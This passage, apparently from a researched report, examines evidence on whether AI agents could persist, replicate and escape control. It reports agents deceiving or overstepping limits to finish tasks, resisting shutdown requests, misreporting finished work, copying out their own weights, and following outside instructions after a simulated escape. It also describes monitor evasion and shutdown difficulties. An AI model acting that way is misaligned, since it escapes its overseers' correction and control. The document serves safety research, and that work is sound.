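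Success rates ranged from 27.6% for Kimi K2.6 to 42.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack on Hugging Face. A different harness raised the best result to 44.8%, but that figure excludes 22 tasks that the harness's safety policy blocked on every attempt. Chen and colleagues gave each agent three attempts at a task and counted the task as solved if any attempt worked. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on a single attempt could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 42%.

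Most failures came before the restart. GPT-5.6 Sol produced valid files for its foothold in 74.9% of the tasks, got the machine to accept them in 56.2%, and had a working foothold in 48.3%. The foothold still worked after all the disruptions in 44.8% of the tasks, so about 93% of the footholds that had worked survived. That share was above 90% for each of the other four models.

Chen and colleagues think models can write configuration files because they saw plenty of them in training, but have more trouble with later steps, such as registering a new service and resolving permission conflicts. Developers want their agents to have these ordinary system administration skills, so this bottleneck could disappear without anybody working on persistence.

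Security controls made much more difference than restarts. In 128 of the tasks, the researchers could switch on common protections, such as accepting only software with a valid signature. With these on, the success rate fell to between 5.5% and 13.3%, or 7 to 17 tasks. These protections make a foothold harder to install but do not find one that is already there, and nobody searched the machines afterwards.

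In all these tasks, the foothold survives rather than the agent. If the agent's harness stops for good, the agent can no longer use the foothold, but another run or a human attacker might. On 19 July, for example, agents found and used leftover material in OpenAI's repository.

### How good is the evidence?

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded 19 studies on how well they support claims about eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would carry over to real use. They used these judgements to derive labels ranging from "highly plausible" to "highly implausible". The labels describe the quality and direction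 of the evidence and are not estimates of probability.

Persistence is not one of the eight properties. The closest is autonomous replication, which Uuk and colleagues define as independently creating and maintaining copies. They call the evidence for it "speculative", their weakest label, because the two studies they examined conflict. They count *RepliBench* as evidence against the ability because models fell short on some of its parts. The evidence in favour is a study by Pan and colleagues, which found, according to Air and colleagues, that a fairly small open-weight model could copy itself in 70% of attempts if it already had access to the target machine.

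These two findings do not really contradict each other, because a model can be good at copying itself to a machine it is allowed to use and still be bad at obtaining and keeping machines. The label comes from the review's rule that one weak result in favour and one against make the whole question speculative. With more lenient scoring, Uuk and colleagues would call autonomous replication "weakly plausible".

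The review also includes no studies after August 2025. Under the same rules, the later Palisade results would probably raise replication to "weakly plausible", because two out of three studies would then agree. They would add little evidence for persistence, since the copies only had to answer one request.

Uuk and colleagues found no study whose results clearly carry over to real use. They suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to produce one for the most dangerous abilities. The most realistic test of persistence would be to release a capable agent onto the internet and see whether anyone could get rid of it, and no ethics board should approve that. The reviewers also preferred influential studies, which tend to have striking positive results, so their collection may overstate what models can do. But the collection is also old, so it probably understates the abilities of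 the newest models.

### Able, but inclined?

In most of these tests, researchers tell the model to replicate or to secure a foothold, so a high score is evidence of what it can do on request. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had not seen a model try to replicate spontaneously, even though the measured ability had risen steeply. If models rarely try without being told to, the scores exaggerate the danger from agents acting on their own initiative, but not the danger from criminals, who can give the same instructions as the researchers.

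This distinction matters a lot when counting refusals. Air and colleagues excluded every run in which a model declined the task. If those runs counted as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate would fall from 33% to 15%. On the third machine of the chain, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 327 of 421 runs, so only 1.4% of all runs produced a working copy. A population of models that mostly refused to replicate would not spread far. But a model that had decided by itself to replicate would have no reason to refuse, and the researchers could get around many refusals by describing the task differently.

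The scores may also be too low. In the *RepliBench* runs, some models reported finishing tasks they had not started, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. Others skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious. An evaluator who counts all of these as inability will underestimate a model that has its own reason to do the work.

The limited evidence on models' inclination to copy themselves suggests that it varies widely with the situation. In a 2024 experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents that said it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. In an earlier experiment at Shanghai AI Laboratory, agents had to keep an overloaded service running. Some copied themselves without being instructed to, and some made far too many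 copies.

An agent may persist without any wish to survive. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing whether agents stop when told to, inserts a shutdown request into recordings of earlier agent runs. Agents that carried on gave reasons including the importance of the task and doubts about whether the request was genuine. The agents in OpenAI's July test likewise kept notes, files and credentials because these were useful for an unfinished task. An evaluation that tests only for signs of self-preservation would miss persistence that arises as a side effect of tenacity.

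### Testing the parts separately

*RepliBench* tests the parts of replication one at a time. According to AISI, a model that cannot do every part probably cannot replicate, but one that can might still fail to put them together.

Separate tests can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose it succeeds 60% of the time in each of the four domains. If the results are independent, it succeeds in all four only 13% of the time. If the conditions that favour one step also favour the others, the figure could be as high as 60%, and we can't tell from separate scores which case applies. Each task also starts in a fresh environment, whereas in a real attempt the agent's earlier mistakes could still affect it. For example, a suspicious payment could lead an investigator to its servers a week later.

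The opposite error is to assume that an agent needs every part. The models in *RepliBench* failed completely at the identity checks that banks use, but this would not hinder a rogue deployment inside an AI company or an agent that used stolen computing power. Agents can also divide the work, as those on OpenAI's message board did, so a group may get through a chain of steps that none of its members could finish alone.

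The newer experiments only partly close this gap. Air and colleagues tested whether an agent could break into a machine and then copy a model, while Chen and colleagues tested whether an agent could install a foothold that survived. Neither study required an agent to copy a model to a new machine and then keep that copy running through a restart. Multiplying the two sets of results would not fill the gap, because they come from different models and different kinds of machine.

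### Nobody removing the copies

These experiments had either no opponent or a very simple one. In *SOCK* it was a monitoring program that did not intervene, and at Shanghai AI Laboratory it was a process that followed one rule. The Palisade experiment had no opponent. *CyberPersistBench* had planned disruptions and fixed protections, but no defender who investigated anything unusual. In a separate kind of study, an assessment of AI companies, METR considered whether staff would find a rogue deployment.

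A foothold that survives a planned restart may be gone within a day once an administrator becomes suspicious. Repeating the restart would not make the test much more demanding, because whatever survives one restart will probably survive the next if nothing has changed in between. If each restart were instead an independent event with a 93% chance of survival, only 48% of working footholds would survive ten. An administrator who learns how an agent hid on one machine can check the others for the same thing, and a high score on today's tests doesn't show how an agent would cope with that.

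More time could also help the agent. Most of these tests give it a single session and one foothold to set up, whereas a real intruder with several weeks could prepare many and replace those it lost. If each attempt at a foothold had a 20% chance of working, ten attempts would give the agent an 89% chance of at least one success. But if each attempt also had a 10% chance of alerting someone, the chance that all ten went unnoticed would be only 35%. Longer tests could produce higher or lower scores depending on figures like these, which the current tests do not provide.

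Real defenders may also do less than a test would assume. Owners left nearly a million computers infected with Conficker for six years, although the remedy was well known. A test against an alert professional team would therefore underestimate how long an agent would last on neglected machines. Testing without any defender would make an agent seem harder to remove from a well-guarded AI company than it is.

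## Could a determined defender remove a rogue deployment?

Without tests of agents against people trying to remove them, the closest substitutes are assessments that compare agents' abilities with the people and safeguards they would face. The conclusions of these assessments depend mainly on whether the agents run inside or outside the developer's own systems.

### METR's assessment of four companies

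METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is the most thorough assessment of the inside case. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, settled which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote the joint public report.

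METR asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. The motive it described in its *Progress Report* (2026) was mundane. Agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. But agents usually work within a limit on computing power, and 80,000 Hours points out that a rogue deployment would be one way around it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to use a particular older model, but the account it had been given was out of credit, so it searched online for somebody offering a free AI model and used that instead.

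On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring varied in quality but had caught many instances of harmful behaviour. METR then considered how much effort by the company a rogue deployment could withstand, and distinguished at least three levels of effort in its published conclusions.

| What the company does | Could a rogue deployment have withstood it in early 2026? |
|---|---|
| Casual oversight by the employee using the agent | Plausibly, if the deployment was minimal |
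| An active investigation | No, if the deployment was of significant size |
| A high-priority effort to shut it down | No |

The second level is about staying hidden, and the third is about surviving once the company knows. A deployment could achieve one without the other. The second finding also does not rule out a very small deployment that an investigation overlooks. Redwood Research's example of ten chips running for an hour would probably be too small and brief to count as significant.

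### Why METR expected removal to succeed

The agents were already strong engineers, completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when they could easily check their progress. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, which are skills a rogue deployment needs once somebody is looking for it.

80,000 Hours connects this unevenness to feedback. An agent trying to speed up a program can measure each attempt and try again, while an agent trying to hide learns little from a success and may not get another attempt after a failure. In METR's tests, agents disguised suspicious commands in ways that made them more conspicuous, and gave incoherent explanations.

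David Rein, the METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, also tested whether models could judge which strategies would get past the company's monitoring. Rein collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies, and the best internal Anthropic models scored near chance at telling them apart. This makes great skill unlikely, but a test with only 32 items could miss a modest ability. A model that judged each strategy correctly 60% of the time would average about 19 right answers, and guessing would do at least that well almost one time in five.

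An investigator also has an easier job than the agents. A rogue deployment leaves traces in billing records, network logs, command histories and the agents' own transcripts. The agents have to make all of these agree, while the investigator needs to find only one inconsistency. The reasoning in the transcripts is especially revealing, because METR found that the most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks. METR thinks monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they could have read Rein's notes the way they can read a model's reasoning.

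Rein estimated that a misaligned Claude trying to get anything substantial done would be caught within a few days, or at most weeks. The earlier example assumed a 5% weekly chance of detection, which gave the agents a 26% chance of lasting six months. If detection instead took three weeks on average, and the risk was constant from week to week, that chance would fall to about 0.02%. But the risk probably differs between deployments. One that is still running after two months is likely to be unusually quiet or well hidden, so its chances of lasting another month are better than the average suggests.

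### How far the finding reaches

METR's conclusion is about what would happen if a company made a serious effort, not whether or how soon it would make one. In July 2026 OpenAI could stop its agents once it decided to, but that decision took weeks.

METR acknowledges that the terms of the pilot also limit how much accountability it could provide. A company could withdraw without a public announcement at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information. The companies could redact such information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor central to the assessment. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR stands by its conclusions.

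A bigger problem is the report's age, because METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second *Frontier Risk Report* appeared to have come out by early December. METR had published several narrower pieces by then. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's arguments from the company's own document, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. METR had much fuller access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

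Neither review repeats the comparison of four companies, so the best evidence about robustness is nine months old and predates the agents that worked together for days in July. The title of the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", which will make repeating the comparison more difficult as well as more urgent. In September, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) described the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent and warned that it is hard to put confident limits on the risk even a few months ahead. Cotra helped lead METR's assessment, so this caution applies to her own work too.

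### Anthropic's two pathways

Anthropic has assessed the same danger in its own models several times, so we can see how its confidence has changed. The first assessment was a practice run in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 contributing significantly to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions.

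In the full report, Anthropic (2025) examined nine "pathways" to such an outcome. The sixth was self-exfiltration followed by autonomous operation. The seventh was a "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which the model starts a copy of itself with weaker safeguards and runs it unmonitored on the company's own systems for at least a few days. The copy could have its own chips or use privileged access to a model that was already running. Anthropic covered shorter deployments, which could still be dangerous, under the sabotage of safety research.

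Anthropic expected self-exfiltration to be easy to notice. It restricts how much data can leave its data centres and requires two people to approve access to the weights, and it thought a model would probably fail visibly many times before it succeeded. It also judged that an escaped Opus 4 could do relatively little. It suggested that catching a model trying to escape might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would add, because the company would learn of the problem and strengthen its defences.

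The internal pathway seemed harder to block. A long-running program would normally become visible to the employee whose permissions the model had used, and chips are so valuable that somebody might ask who was using them. Anthropic rated both defences as weak and relied more on the model lacking both the ability and a consistent motive.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted the conclusions on both pathways and found the reasoning and information behind them sufficient. METR's main disagreement was a more general concern that Opus 4 might be capable of simple misaligned reasoning that never appeared in its written thoughts. METR considered this unlikely and did not think it created a significant risk of sabotage.

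Later editions kept the two pathways separate, but the reasons for confidence grew weaker. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR again agreed that both pathways contributed little risk, but its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objected that very little evidence supported an upper limit on what the model could do alone. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's employees. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

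By April 2026, when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, it had lowered several of its ratings.

| Reason for confidence | Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment: the model is unlikely to try | Moderate | Weak |
| Internal deployment: staff would notice the use of computing power | Weak | Weak |
| Self-exfiltration: the company would detect an attempt | Strong | Weak |
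| Self-exfiltration: security around the weights | Moderate | Weak |
| Self-exfiltration: an escaped model could do limited harm | Moderate | Moderate |

The categories changed slightly between the two assessments, so the comparison is approximate. The first row changed because Anthropic now considered it somewhat plausible that Mythos Preview would start a rogue deployment to get around a restriction while working on a task. METR had described the same ordinary motive. Anthropic had no evidence that the model would then use the deployment for anything worse.

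The April assessment also argues that a long-running rogue deployment must get past both the safeguards that exist when it starts and those the company adds later. Each attempt to get past a new safeguard is another chance of being caught, and Anthropic doubted that Mythos Preview could stay coherent and covert for several months. Rogue agents in Cotra's scenario gain from every new model, but waiting also gives defenders time to add better monitors. A company can run those monitors over logs it stored months earlier and may find evidence that its older tools missed.

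### The August 2026 edition

Anthropic's August report covers models up to 15 July, including an unreleased one it calls Model 2. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", up from "very low".

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a reader's guide to the August report, explains the role of persistence in Anthropic's argument about reversible harm. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would have to make many attempts, that monitors could see some of them, and that staff would notice at least one and correct the problem.

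That reasoning does not work for irreversible harm, where a single success may be enough. When the model is used inside the company, Anthropic considers self-exfiltration and a persistent rogue deployment the likely routes to irreversible harm. These are also the two pathways in which the agents keep running outside the company's control. Anthropic therefore comes close to treating persistence as the point where harm becomes irreversible, though it expects to stop both before they cause a catastrophe.

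The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that a persistent internal deployment, at least as Anthropic defines it, would probably be detected. But he is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future attempts at self-exfiltration, and he sees no reason to assume that the consequences would be mild if Model 2 escaped. He also points out that Anthropic did not notice its models' unintended internet access during cybersecurity tests until events at OpenAI prompted a review of past runs. This counts against an argument that relies on the defender noticing a rogue deployment. It counts less against the argument from old records, because Anthropic discovered the access by searching them.

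### Could anyone shut down escaped agents?

METR concluded in its November 2024 analysis of rogue replication that authorities would find it very hard to shut down computer clusters that escaped agents kept hidden. METR's researchers disagreed about how large the population of rogue agents would become, and METR gave rogue replication lower priority than other dangers.

One participant in an online debate about escaped agents argues that rogue AI systems of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, even with a concerted global effort. Suitable chips are spread around the world, and nobody keeps track of most of them. Some companies rent them out with few identity checks, and a country that wanted to attract AI businesses might keep its rules lax while others tightened theirs. The participant also compares rogue agents to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which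 governments have rarely eliminated entirely, even at great expense.

Others object that a larger operation is easier to detect because it leaves more evidence for investigators. They add that crime may be hard to prevent, but agents would have to buy large amounts of computing power from a fairly small number of businesses, which a government can regulate. The first participant partly agrees and thinks the world could cut rogue agents off from most AI chips.

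The hardware is a considerable obstacle for the largest models. One participant supposes that the weights take up five terabytes, far more than a server with eight high-end chips can hold in memory, so the model would need about eight to twelve such servers linked together. At an invented price of $2 per chip per hour, ten servers would cost $3,840 a day, or about $1.4 million a year. Agents that stole $100 million a year could afford about 70 of these ten-server installations. Each installation could run many agents at once, so the agents would amount to a serious criminal organisation, but a tiny one next to a leading AI company.

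The agents would also have to obtain the money. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to earn as much as possible. It earned nothing in any of four runs. At the price above, the $5,000 would have paid for one installation for about 31 hours. The test provides little evidence about whether agents could steal the money.

Escaped agents could also fall behind as AI companies release better models, which defenders can use to search for them. The agents would keep the same weights unless they could train themselves further. They might switch to a newer open-weight model, but defenders could use that model too, and would have far more hardware to run it on.

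### Removing every copy, or enough of them

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Suppose 50 separate groups of agents exist and authorities have a 90% chance of removing each one within a year. On average, they would remove 45. The agents could do much less harm with five groups left, but the authorities would have only about a 0.5% chance of removing all 50. Even with a 99% chance against each group, they would remove all 50 only about 61% of the time.

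So governments could keep the population small, as the optimists argue, and some of it could still survive, as the pessimists argue. A small remainder matters if it can grow again. Five groups that doubled in number every six months would be back to 50 in about 20 months, so governments would have to keep searching indefinitely.

The example assumes that the groups are independent, but copies of one model would tend to be detectable in the same ways. The developer would also have the original weights and could study how the model behaves when it tries to hide. This could raise the chance of removing every group well above 0.5%, at least until the groups began to differ.

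States can do things that no company can, such as seizing servers, freezing payments and restricting the sale of chips. They have also cooperated across borders, as they did against the Emotet botnet. But the police could remove Emotet remotely through its own control servers, and escaped agents running their own weights would have no equivalent servers for the police to use.

The agents would also be unlikely to give themselves up. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Opus 4 rarely attempted self-exfiltration. But when researchers made it appear that the model was already running on an outside server with new instructions, it was very likely to follow them and unlikely to delete itself or report what had happened. Anthropic later pointed out that if a stolen copy were on a poorly protected server, criminals could steal it again. They would then still have a working model even if a defender shut down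 the original agents.

One participant in the online debate argues that a model that can't avoid an easy shutdown could not be much of a threat as an independent rogue agent. Another replies that it could still do serious damage inside the company that built it, where it may start with wide access and few controls. This is a good reason to give escaped agents lower priority, whether or not it was METR's reason.

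### Owning the machines and relying on the agents

An AI company can stop all its machines at once, so how quickly copies replace one another need not matter on those machines. While they are off, the company can also preserve evidence and search without rushing.

The defender's disadvantage is that it may need the agents' help. Companies use their own models to monitor other agents and to go through records that are too long for people to read. They can test a monitor by showing it invented examples of misconduct, but a model that recognised the examples as tests might report those and ignore real cases. A company that distrusted all its models would have to investigate more slowly, using people, older software or another developer's model.

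In 2025 Anthropic listed developments that would cast doubt on its assurances. One was models doing nearly all the important work in a critical safety or security function, with no human expert regularly reviewing that work closely enough. Another was using a new model in a relevant setting where fewer than 25 technical staff could meaningfully see what it was doing. Owning the machines is much less useful to a defender if nobody outside the suspected group understands what is running on them.

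Outside the company, police and hosting companies don't depend on the escaped agents, so they can distrust them completely and investigate with other models. But they don't own the machines, and may need a warrant, a foreign government's help or a reluctant business's cooperation for each one. They also can't stop everything at once without disrupting innocent users, so it matters again how fast the copies replace lost ones.

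An early discovery helps more if the model's weights have not left the company's machines. A company that finds a rogue deployment there after a week can then still shut everything down and rebuild. If the weights left on the second day, the same discovery gives investigators a useful start, but the company can no longer end the rogue deployment by itself.
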